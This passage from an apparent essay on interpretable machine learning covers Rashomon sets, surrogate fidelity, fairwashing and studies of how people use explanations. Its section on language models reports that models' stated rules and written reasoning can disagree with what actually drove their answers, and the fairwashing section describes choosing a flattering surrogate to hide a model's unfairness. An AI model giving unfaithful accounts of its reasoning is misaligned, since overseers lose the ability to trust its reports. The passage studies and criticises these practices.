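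A count of a trillion trees overstates the number of different reasons, because two trees that test the same inputs in a different order count separately even if they always agree. A more informative measure is how much the good trees depend on each input. Xin and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest importance of each input across the set. In predicting who would accept a coupon for a bar, how often people already went to bars was the most important input in every good tree. In the reoffending data, the number of prior offences was very important in some good trees, but the researchers do not report that it dominated in all of them.

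Later programs are designed to reduce the computation needed for the search. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set* had to store or sample enormous sets, while *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces the trees in order from best to worst score, so a user can stop after any number. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of finding every tree. Their program quickly estimates how good a partial tree could become and drops those that look too poor. They report that it usually recovers almost the whole set and runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier programs. They also prove that a modified version finds every near-best list of simple rules, within given limits on the inputs and the depth.

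Most of these programs need yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to decide beforehand where "near" begins. *ArborEnum* (2026) is the first to list all the near-best trees exactly while using the order of the original numbers. Its experiments show that a coarse conversion to yes-or-no inputs can miss many good trees and important inputs. An engineer who allowed only one cutoff for "near" might wrongly conclude that few trees fit the data well.

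There has been less work on rule lists. *Falling Trees* includes an approximate search for falling rule lists, in which the predicted risk decreases with each rule. The search was built for comparison with the paper's own method, because no other way of finding such a set existed.

### Several reasons for one decision

Suppose the yard vehicle is moving fast on wet ground with its wipers on, and it slows. One list in the Rashomon set slows it because the ground is wet, and another because the wipers are on. Both lists fit the log about equally well.

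If the wipers list was installed, the vehicle slowed because its wipers were on, and an investigator can confirm this from the trace. That explanation holds however many other lists would have scored as well. But if the Rashomon set contains a list with a different rule that scored just as well, the engineers cannot conclude that a rule describes how the yard works just because it is in the best-scoring list.

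The choice of model can also change the decision, which gives the person affected a stronger complaint. The pneumonia project shows how this happens. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues compared eight kinds of model and found that the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Among the models with a fixed set of inputs, one used 6 and others used all 46. The researchers estimated that telling a standard statistical model apart from its rivals would take between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

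The models nevertheless made mistakes about different patients. Five of them each selected the 60% of test patients they rated most likely to survive. Of the patients who died, 144 were selected by at least one model, but only 33 by all five, and 58 by just one. For each of those 58, the other four models correctly left the patient out. A hospital using the one model that got it wrong could not have told the patient's family that the data supported no other prediction.

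An assessor could ask whether every near-best model gives the same output for a case. If every near-best yard list slows the vehicle, the log supports slowing down, even though it does not establish the reason. If some of the lists do not slow it, the output depends on which list the engineers chose, and they should be able to explain that choice because the log alone does not justify it.

Agreement between models is also limited evidence that a rule is justified, because all the models learn from the same records. Caruana and colleagues report that the rule learner, a logistic regression and the newer model all predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Even if every model in the Rashomon set had agreed, sending these patients home would have been no safer.

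A large set is also useful because, as Heile and colleagues point out, once a program has listed it, a simple search can find models that use certain inputs or fit a causal hypothesis. The yard engineers could keep only the lists that use "wet" and lose almost no accuracy. They prefer "wet" because of what they know about tyres and water, so that knowledge and the braking tests behind it justify the choice. If they were wrong about tyres, they could not discover the mistake from the log.

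### What experts catch and miss

Choosing rules this way depends on people who can tell a good rule from a bad one. The pneumonia project is one well-documented case, with mixed results.

The researchers caught the asthma rule, and it affected which model they chose. Their neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. But the team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They could have fixed that problem, but they rejected the networks because they could not see what else might need fixing. They used logistic regression instead because they could change its weight on asthma by hand.

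The reviewers also missed some patterns. In the newer model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause, as with asthma, is earlier and more aggressive care, but say this needs further investigation. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that nobody noticed such patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The speaker believes the neural network had learned those patterns anyway.

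Reviewing one readable model does not reliably check another model trained on the same data. Reviewing even the readable model can take a lot of work. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested in 1997 had between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 475 conditions per set. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it had a single condition and an absurd conclusion. A rule with four conditions, one of them a proxy, would be harder to spot.

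Experts can also accept a plausible explanation for a pattern too readily, before establishing that the pattern is real. In the newer model, the risk of death jumps at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might affect people's insurance and activity, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an artefact of the model, and that they cannot yet tell which details are real.

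A repaired rule also needs checking. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to fix the asthma pattern in their model. Engineers can remove asthma's effect, or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The second requires an expert to decide the size of the increase, because it cannot be determined from the records. If the engineers instead delete the asthma input and retrain the model, it may recover part of the effect through related inputs, such as wheezing, which is in the pneumonia data and is common in people with asthma. Caruana's team warn in general terms that removing an input and retraining changes the effects of the remaining inputs.

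The yard engineers could make it harder for reviewers to approve a rule by inventing a reason for it. Before showing anyone the list of rules, they could ask experienced drivers which readings should make the vehicle slow down, and then investigate every rule that differs from the answers. They could also test the drivers by planting a few known bad rules, including one with "wipers on", and counting how many the drivers reject. If the drivers approve most of the planted rules, their approval of the other rules is weak evidence that those rules are safe.

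## When a neural network is part of the system

The yard engineers could at least read their lists, including the faulty ones. In many real vehicles, a neural network turns camera images into readings such as "obstacle", and a network may also choose the action. Rules can then take the network's outputs as their inputs, imitate a network that still makes the decisions, or replace the network. A language model can also write that it followed a rule. The operator could see the message "Rule 2: obstacle and near, so stop" on her screen in any of these systems, but what she could conclude from it would depend on the system.

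### Rules over inputs that a network produces

Suppose a neural network trained on labelled images supplies the "obstacle" reading from a camera, and the rule list still decides what to do. The trace is faithful from that reading onwards, and the abductive and contrastive explanations are correct as statements about the list, but none of them explains how the network got from the image to "obstacle". When a doctor asked MYCIN where a laboratory result came from, the program could only cite the doctor's own answer. The yard trace similarly stops at the network's output.

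The label on such an input can mislead, because "obstacle" means whatever the network learned to respond to. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a network that read chest x-rays and was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine and not the patient's condition. If a hospital passed this network's output to the rule "if the x-ray shows pneumonia, admit", the trace would show pneumonia for a patient whose only distinguishing feature was the machine. This is harder to catch than the rule about windscreen wipers, because a reviewer could see the word "wipers" in that rule.

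Engineers therefore have to test the input separately from the rules. If the camera model misses 2% of obstacles, the vehicle will miss at least 2% of the stops that rule 2 should cause, however good the rule is. The miss rate may also be higher in some conditions than it is on average. If a tenth of the obstacles appear at night, and the model misses 11% of those but only 1% of the rest, it still misses 2% overall. An investigator can replay the list from the five readings alone, but to replay the camera model she also needs the image and the version of the network that processed it.

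### Rules that imitate a network

In a second arrangement, the network makes the decision and the rules only describe it. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) warns against confusing a rule-based model, which makes decisions, with a rule-based explanation of another model. The explanatory rules form a surrogate. To build one, engineers run the network on many states, record its outputs, and give a rule-learning algorithm those outputs in place of the right answers. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), methods that use decision trees in this way assume that a good enough approximation shares the statistical properties of the complex model.

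The usual measure of that approximation is fidelity. Write b for the network, c for the surrogate and X for a set of test inputs. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define it as

fidelity(c) = (1/|X|) × Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)],

where the sum runs over every x in X, and 1[...] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't. Fidelity is therefore the share of test inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree.

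Suppose a network drives the yard vehicle, and engineers test a surrogate on 10,000 logged states, of which 100 are hazardous. The surrogate agrees with the network on all 9,900 ordinary states and on 40 of the hazardous ones. Its fidelity is 99.4% overall (9,940/10,000) but only 40% on the hazardous states. An assessor who uses the surrogate to predict the vehicle's behaviour in a hazard will be wrong about 60% of the time.

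A surrogate can have 99% fidelity and still be wrong in every hazardous state. If the network stops in the 100 hazardous states and goes in all the others, a surrogate with only the default "go" has a fidelity of 99%. The penalty for each rule makes this problem worse, because it can exclude a rule for a rare hazard.

The direction of the 60 disagreements also matters. If the surrogate's output is "stop" where the network's is "go", the assessor will believe that the vehicle stops for hazards it would hit. If the outputs are the other way round, she may reject a vehicle that is safe in those states. The engineers should report fidelity separately for hazardous states and for each output, and with only 60 disagreements, they should list each one. Fidelity measures only how well the surrogate matches the network, so a surrogate with 100% fidelity repeats every mistake the network makes.

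### Same outputs, different reasons

Now suppose the surrogate agrees with the network on all 10,000 states. It includes the rule "if fast and wet, slow", but the network slows when its camera shows the vehicle's wipers moving. If the engineers recorded the log only in the rain, the two would still agree, and an assessor would conclude that the vehicle slows on wet ground. But when the rain stops and the wipers are off, the vehicle won't slow, even if the ground is still wet.

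Rudin makes the same point about predicting reoffending. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race, and in the data she knows of, race is correlated with both. A fairly accurate surrogate could therefore contain a rule that predicts a person's arrest because they are black, even though the original model never used race. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlations with age and criminal history. Such a score can still treat racial groups very differently, so her objection to ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works doesn't show that COMPAS is fair.

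Agreement on every possible input would be much stronger evidence than agreement on a log. If the network took only the five yes-or-no readings, an engineer could run all 32 combinations. A surrogate that matched the network on all of them would have the same abductive and contrastive explanations, because these depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. The match would still not show how the network computes its outputs, just as the inputs and outputs could not show which of the two yard programs had run. An engineer needs to know how the network works inside to repair it, and editing the surrogate does not change the network in the vehicle. With camera images, there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

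### A surrogate chosen to flatter

Many different rule lists can imitate a network about equally well, so a company can choose the one that looks best. Aïvodji and his co-authors call this fairwashing when the company uses it to make an unfair model look fair, and they built a program, LaundryML, to show that it works. The program adapts the search for optimal rule lists by Angelino and her co-authors. It looks for lists that minimise

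(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK,

where disagreement is the share of people for whom the list and the original model give different outputs, K is the number of rules, and β sets how much fairness counts. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of people who get a given prediction.

The original models were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. One used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted reoffending in Florida. In each case, the researchers imagined a group of people suing over their treatment and looked for one list to explain all the decisions about that group. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest, then chose the one with the highest fidelity.

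| Prediction | Fidelity of chosen list | Unfairness of list | Unfairness of forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.908 | 0.058 | 0.13 |
| Reoffending (racial groups) | 0.748 | 0.080 | 0.17 |

Aïvodji and colleagues then ran an auditing tool on the forests and the lists. Being male was the second most important input in the forest that predicted income, but it ranked last in the chosen list. The search was even easier when only one person complained, because the list had to match the forest's output only for her. For each of the 2,634 women examined in the income data, the program found a list that gave her the same rejection and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

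The reoffending list's predictions differ from the forest's for about one person in four, so an auditor who asked for its fidelity would have good reason to reject it. The income list is harder to reject. Fidelity also tended to be slightly lower for people outside the group that sued, so testing a list on new cases may help to expose one made specifically for that group. The team repeated the income experiment with a neural network as the original model and again found lists that could pass as explanations.

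An auditor who can obtain the original model's outputs can measure this kind of unfairness without a surrogate, by comparing the two groups' outputs directly. In a safety assessment, a company could likewise search for a rule list that agrees with its vehicle's network in most states and includes a reassuring rule about pedestrians. The assessor would do better to examine what the network itself did in the hazardous states, or to build the surrogate herself.

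### Rules for one decision at a time

Some programs produce a rule for each decision instead of imitating the whole network. The survey *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes two of them. LORE uses a decision tree as a local surrogate and reports the path that the case follows through the tree, along with rules that would have led to a different output. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, returns a single rule whose conditions are meant to be enough for the model's output near that case. It checks the rule only on sampled variations of the case, so it doesn't prove that the conditions are sufficient.

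The original Anchors paper left open how to find anchors that conflict with each other. Siala and colleagues addressed this with the method they used on decision sets. They repeated the paper's experiments on three data sets, about income, reoffending and loans, with four kinds of model for each. They generated an anchor for every validation case and then used a SAT solver to search for pairs of anchors with different outputs that could apply to the same input.

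The solver found contradictory pairs in all 12 combinations of data and model. These pairs made up between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs with different outputs. For the neural networks, the shares were 0.52% on reoffending, 1.07% on loans and 3.61% on income, which came to 3,212 pairs. The more accurate models tended to have fewer contradictions.

A model gives one output for each input, so if two anchors with different outputs both apply to an input, at least one of them does not guarantee the output it states. A defender of Anchors can reply that each rule is meant to hold only near its own case, and that the contradictory input may be far from both cases or may never occur. But the text of a rule does not show where it stops applying, so an operator who reads "if obstacle and near, stop" will expect it to hold on later occasions too.

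The share of contradictory pairs also doesn't show how many anchors are false. One false anchor can contradict many true ones. The test misses any false anchor that no other anchor contradicts, so a program whose only rule was false would pass.

### Extracting rules from a graph network

Another way to avoid false rules is to compute exact explanations first and build general rules from them. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) does this for a graph network, which classifies linked items. Its examples include research papers linked by citations, where the network assigns each paper a topic using the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away.

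They chose a simple type of graph network whose score for each topic is a weighted sum of the words present. This makes it easy to check whether a set of words is sufficient:

1. Keep the words in the set.
2. Remove every other word that supports the predicted topic against a rival, and leave every other word that counts against it.
3. If the predicted topic still scores at least as high as every rival, the set is sufficient, because no other removal of words could do more damage.

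Their program starts with all the words and tries to drop them one at a time, as the earlier method freed the yard vehicle's readings. The explanations are exact, at least if words can only be removed, not added. Some are very long. In PubMed, a collection of medical papers, half of the explanations had 292 or more entries and the longest had 45,288.

The next step turns these explanations into general rules. For each item, the program records which features appear in its explanation and how many links away they are. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output from this record, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The researchers compared the rules with those from LogicXGNN, an earlier method. In the table, BAShapes is an artificial network, and the other three are collections of papers.

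| Data | Fidelity | Rules | Fidelity of LogicXGNN | Rules of LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The rules test whether a word is in the explanation of the network's output for a paper, not whether it is in the paper itself. The program needs that output to compute the explanation, so the tree receives information about the answer it is supposed to predict. Someone with a new paper could not apply the 31 PubMed rules without first running the network. A fidelity of 99.9% under these conditions is weaker evidence than the same figure for rules that use the original inputs.

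Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the general rules, unlike the individual explanations, are not guaranteed to be sufficient. To use the method on a more complex graph network, they suggest first imitating it with a network of the simple type, which adds another approximation.

### Planting a rule and looking for it

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a network's output against the true reason, because they don't know it. One solution is to build a known rule into the network and see whether the explanation reveals it. *AIDE* (2024) labels training messages by a rule such as "all French messages are spam", but includes some that break it. The method under test explains an output by showing training examples, and passes if they include both messages that follow the rule and messages that break it.

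Before judging the explanation, the researchers check that the model learned the rule. If the model relies on something other than French, an explanation that never mentions French may be right. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) used the same kind of test and found that the RIF method did poorly. RIF treats training examples that the model fits badly as clutter and leaves them out, including the messages that break the rule.

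A larger benchmark, in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), shows how much the preliminary check matters. It gave five models written instructions to let a certain cue, or combination of cues, override the usual decision. The smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) followed the instruction in only 33.7% of tests, and the largest (27 billion) in 96.5%. Without the check, the researchers would have blamed the explanation methods for missing a rule that the smallest model mostly wasn't using.

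One case involves a 23-year-old woman arriving at an emergency department with a continuous seizure and in shock. Either condition is enough for the model to put her in the "immediate" category. A common explanation method removes one word at a time and measures how much the output changes. Here it underestimates the effect of the shock, because the seizure alone is enough to keep the output the same. The same problem occurred when the yard vehicle had both a sensor fault and a nearby obstacle, and neither passed the "but for" test. Methods that remove words in groups found both of the woman's conditions.

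A planted rule gives researchers a known answer to check a method against, which is rare in this field. But planted rules are short and clear, and the patterns a network learns on its own may not be. Passing the test is therefore only modest evidence for a method, although failing it is strong evidence against one.

### Rudin's argument for replacing the network

Rudin thinks that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. By "explanation" she means a separate model that imitates the original. Her argument has five premises:

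1. Opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones.
2. A surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original perfectly, people could use it and discard the original.
3. Even a correct explanation may omit too much. A map of where a network "looks" in a picture can be nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "flute".
4. People can't easily combine an opaque score with facts it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.
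5. An opaque model with a surrogate attached gives people more chances to make mistakes and leaves engineers with two models to debug.

For the last of these, she notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 items of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error. The three-rule list that Angelino's algorithm found for predicting reoffending uses only age, sex and the number of past offences. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

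The premise about accuracy matters because people would have a reason to accept an opaque model if it saved more lives. Rudin's claim applies mainly to structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. She describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, in which the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came when the team could read the models, spot errors in the data and correct them. She also argues from theory that if many models fit the data about equally well (a large Rashomon set), at least one of them is probably simple.

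The pneumonia project seems to be a counterexample, because its researchers gave up a more accurate neural network for a logistic regression they could inspect. Rudin could answer that logistic regression was not the best interpretable model possible, and that a comparison on fixed data leaves out what the team would have learned by improving the data. That may be right, but it has to be shown for each application. She proposes that organisations selling an opaque model should at least have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would test her premise.

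Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates but not to every kind of explanation. The sets of words that Cavalcante and Rocha compute for single papers are exactly sufficient under their assumptions and don't imitate the whole network. Such explanations are harder to compute for more complex networks and can have thousands of entries, so Rudin could still object that they don't make sense to people.

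Perception is the harder case for Rudin because a pixel means nothing by itself, so nobody can write a short rule list over the pixels of a camera image. She proposes a network with a prototype layer. During training, this layer finds parts of the training images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new picture, the network compares its parts with these prototypes and adds up the similarities. It displays the same prototypes it used in the calculation, so the explanation is not added afterwards. She reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from.

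This is a real improvement on a map of the image regions that influenced the network's output, but the network also learns how to measure similarity. The yard operator could see that the camera model matched a dark patch on the ground with a pallet from a training image, but not whether it did so because of the shape, the colour or the shadow. The input "obstacle" would be easier to check than before, though harder than a line in a rule list.

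Rudin writes that she had not yet met a high-stakes application that needed an opaque model, though she doesn't claim that such a model is never necessary. She accepts that interpretable models take more computation and expert time to build. Even a rule list needs some computation before a person can tell which of its conditions were enough for a decision.

### Rules that take the network's place

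Engineers can train a network, learn rules from its outputs, and install only the rules in the vehicle. This is called policy distillation when the network is a policy, meaning it chooses an action in each state.

The engineers would build the rules as they would build a surrogate, but here the rules make the decisions. A trace of the rules is faithful because they are the program that runs. Fidelity now measures how closely the rules reproduce the network, rather than how well they explain the vehicle. A close match matters because the network may have been good at driving.

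If the surrogate with a fidelity of 99.4% replaces a network that acted correctly in all 100 hazardous states, and the vehicle has only two possible outputs, the new vehicle will act wrongly in 60 of those states. Each of those failures will have a perfectly faithful trace. The network's safety tests provide little evidence about the new vehicle, so the engineers have to repeat them with the rules controlling it. Testing the rules on a log of the network's driving isn't enough, because the log may leave out situations that arise only when the rules are in control. For example, if the rules brake slightly later than the network did, the vehicle will end up closer to obstacles than it ever was in the log.

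### Trees that explain a safety shield

A network can also keep control while a separate program, called a shield, removes actions that are too risky. The network then chooses from those that remain. This is common in research on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. A shield is usually a large table that lists the allowed actions for every state, so people find it almost as hard to read as the network.

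Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this table into small decision trees. They start from a model of the world that gives the probability of each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. The risk of an action over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum covers all possible next states, and risk(s′, h − 1) is the lowest risk achievable from s′ in the remaining steps. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a limit that the user sets. A state is "safe" if the shield allows every action, "critical" if it allows only some, "dangerous" if every action exceeds the limit, and "unsafe" if the accident has already happened. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action.

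The explanation has three levels. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The first level is a tree, built in advance by the program, that classifies the state as "critical" because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second is a tree that shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is below 5 metres. The third traces what would happen if the vehicle kept its speed. It would move to position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

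Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the trees in a highway simulation and in a task of steering an aircraft along a taxiway's centreline. The table gives the number of entries in the shield and the number of nodes in each tree, with an average for the action trees.

| Task | Shield | Single tree | Category tree | Action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
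| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway, version 1 | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiway, version 2 | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helps most when the car can change its speed. With three lanes and a fixed speed, a single tree for the whole shield has only 18 nodes, so splitting it helps little. The trees are small partly because they can test quantities that a user defines, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The researchers want to automate the definition of these quantities in future.

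The program grows the category tree until the tree classifies every state exactly as the risk analysis does. Its fidelity is therefore 100% over all the states in the model, including the hazardous ones, which is an advantage over an ordinary surrogate. This is possible because the shield is a finite table, but nobody has such a table for a camera network.

The trees explain only the shield, so if it allows two actions, they don't show why the network chose one over the other. They also depend on the model of the world. If braking distances in the yard are longer than the model assumes, the shield will allow unsafe actions, and the trees will accurately show why it classified them as safe. An investigator should also ask for a record of what the network would have chosen without the shield, because if it would have braked anyway, the shield made no difference to that stop.

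The researchers used only the trees' size to measure how understandable they are, and mention a user study as future work. In a grid-world task, the program took about two seconds to learn a tree, which is fast enough for an investigator but could be too slow for the operator of a moving vehicle.

### When a language model says which rule it followed

A language model can take the yard rules as written text, read a description of the scene and reply "stop, under rule 2". The model generates this reply in the same way as any other text, even though it looks like a trace. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees a connection between such a report and the process behind the model's behaviour. The paper also describes how to check the report by applying the stated rule and seeing whether it leads to the model's decision.

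*Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) compared the answers and explanations of five fairly small language models. The task was to apply a decision tree, so there was a correct path to report. When the researchers trained the models to give both without reasoning first, 97.5% to 99.5% of the explanations were correct, but only 45% to 52% of the answers were. Answers agreed with their explanations in 44% to 51% of cases. The models could describe the correct path through the tree, but their answers often didn't follow it.

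When the models wrote out their reasoning before giving an answer and an explanation, the two agreed in at least 99.5% of cases. The explanations were correct less often than before, in 72% to 88% of cases, but a wrong explanation nearly always came with a wrong answer. This is an improvement for a safety investigator, who can find the mistake by reading the explanation. The agreement doesn't prove that the written reasoning produced the answer, however. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites earlier work in which a hint in the question decided a model's answer but the model's written reasoning didn't mention it.

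In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to give particular weights to the features of a choice, then asked them what weights they used. The reported weights correlated with those that guided their decisions, and further training on accurate reports improved the match. The models could not have been guessing from general knowledge, because reports from the same models without this training had almost no correlation with the new weights (0.10 for GPT-4o and −0.01 for GPT-4o-mini). The researchers take no position on whether the models observe their own processing.

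More recent evidence gives less reason to accept a stated rule without checking it. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports a very small experiment in which a frontier model, called twice with identical input, gave identical answers on the test cases but stated rules that differed on 450 other valid inputs. If the model decided in the same way both times, at least one of the stated rules was wrong, and the test cases could not show which.

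A convincing admission of error is not much help either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to pick out a text by a teenager, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their judgements. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but in the blind test it had been the least accurate of the six and had stated the highest confidence.

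In the yard, the engineers could use the language model only to turn a driver's message into the five readings, and let the rule list make the decision. The trace would then be faithful, and the engineers could check each reading against the message. *Owned Edits* tested a similar arrangement. Three models running on the researchers' own machines each converted 30 written test reports into fields without a mistake, and an ordinary search program then recovered the planted rule from those fields.

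## Tests with people

To find out whether the remote operator can use an explanation, researchers have to give explanations to people and measure what they do. An engineer can check whether an explanation matches the program that ran, and braking tests can show whether the rules suit the yard, but neither check shows whether the operator can use the explanation.

### What an experiment can measure

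Researchers often say that they are testing whether people "understand" a system, but they measure different things under that name. Take an operator who has the yard list in front of her. The vehicle stops for a sensor fault or for an obstacle at a short distance. Otherwise it slows if it is moving fast on wet ground, and if none of this applies it goes. An experimenter could measure at least seven things:

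| Measure | Question or task | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | No fault, distant obstacle, fast, wet. What will the vehicle do? | "Slow" |
| Predicting it after a change | What would it do in the same case on dry ground? | "Go" |
| Naming the decisive condition | It stopped with a fault, a distant obstacle, low speed and dry ground. Which reading decided this? | "The fault" |
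| Catching a wrong decision | The camera shows a person close by, but the range finder shows a long distance and the output is "go". Is that right? | "No" |
| Deciding better with the system | In each of 30 scenes, stop the vehicle or let it go. | More correct choices with the vehicle's output on screen than without it |
| Relying on it only when it is right | The same 30 scenes, some with a wrong output | She accepts the right outputs and overrules the wrong ones |
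| Satisfaction | How clear was the explanation, from 1 to 5? | A high rating |

Researchers call the first of these simulatability. An operator can answer the first three questions using only the list and the readings. To catch the wrong decision, she also has to look at the yard, because the list prescribes "go" for those readings. She could therefore answer the first three questions correctly and still let the vehicle hit someone.

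Counting correct choices can also hide how an operator relied on the system. Suppose the vehicle's output is right in 20 of the 30 scenes. One operator accepts 18 of the right outputs and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. She rejects the other 4 wrong ones, so she makes 18 + 4 = 22 correct choices. Another accepts 16 of the right outputs and 4 of the wrong ones, and also makes 16 + 6 = 22. But if the wrong outputs are all "go" with a person in the way, the first operator has let six accidents happen and the second four.

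### Reading rules off the page

The easiest experiments give people the whole model and ask them to apply it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reviews several that compare formats. In one of these, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), people working on credit scoring preferred decision tables and were more accurate with them than with the other formats. A decision table shows combinations of conditions with their outputs, so readers can look up a case instead of working down a list. Lakkaraju and her co-authors ran a similar comparison for their decision sets and found that people were faster and more accurate at describing what the model would do with a set than with a list.

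Comparisons between explanation formats rarely identify which feature of a format made the difference. Lage and colleagues therefore used only decision sets and varied one kind of complexity at a time. They wrote the sets by hand and made them about recommending meals or medicines for aliens, so that participants could not answer from outside knowledge. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables when an alien is calm, or when it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants had to choose a recommendation that fitted the rules, check a proposed one, or work out whether changing one observation would change whether a recommendation was suitable. The team recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no long breaks.

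People slowed down most when the rules introduced more intermediate concepts, taking up to about 20 seconds longer to answer. Adding or lengthening rules increased answer times by around 10 seconds. Repeating the same condition in several rules added a few seconds at most, and the effect was not statistically significant.

Participants took longer when rules used named concepts. In the yard, an engineer might define "hazard" as "obstacle and near" and then write "if hazard, stop". Compared with writing the conditions out in each rule, using named concepts added about 8 seconds in the meal task and 13 seconds in the medicine task. Lage and colleagues suggest that a reader scanning for "obstacle" may find it harder to locate the right line. Their participants also saw the names for the first time in each question, whereas an operator would use "hazard" every day, so the delay might disappear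 with practice.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer over hard questions. An operator with three seconds to act can't take longer, so the same complexity might cause her to make mistakes.

People answered questions about a change less accurately than they made plain predictions, and took 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment. An operator with a stopped vehicle has a question of this kind, so displaying the contrastive explanation would be better than leaving her to work it out from the rules.

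### Learning from one explanation at a time

Operators often see explanations of one decision at a time and have to work out the rules themselves. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested how well people do this. Their 45 participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and used a fictitious system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual, based on factors such as temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep.

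One group saw rules that contrasted the advice with an alternative. For example, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Another group saw two similar past cases, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been. The third group saw only the advice. After 18 cases, all participants had to predict the advice in 30 new situations, without explanations, and name the factor that decided it.

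The rules helped people name the decisive factor but did not significantly improve their predictions of the advice. The past cases did not help with either task. The situations may have been too easy to show much benefit, since the group without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

Several participants said they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know the reason behind a rule. Clancey had met the same request decades earlier with MYCIN. In the yard, an operator who reads a hundred messages such as "stopped: obstacle and near" may learn which readings matter, but not the order of the rules or where "near" begins. If she needs to predict what the vehicle will do, it would be safer to teach her the rule list before her first shift and test her on it.

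### Game rules that helped and harmed

A stricter test is whether people get better at a task by studying what a machine has learned about it. The computer scientist Donald Michie called a program that passes this test an ultra-strong learner. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which a program passed. People who received the program's learned definition of a concept classified new examples better than people who received only the examples the program had learned from.

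Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether learned rules could also do harm. They define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the examples and the explanation − accuracy after studying the examples alone,

so that a negative number means the explanation made people worse. Their program learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses. In three trials with that game they found no consistent effect, partly because the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, with the same possible moves and winning positions underneath.

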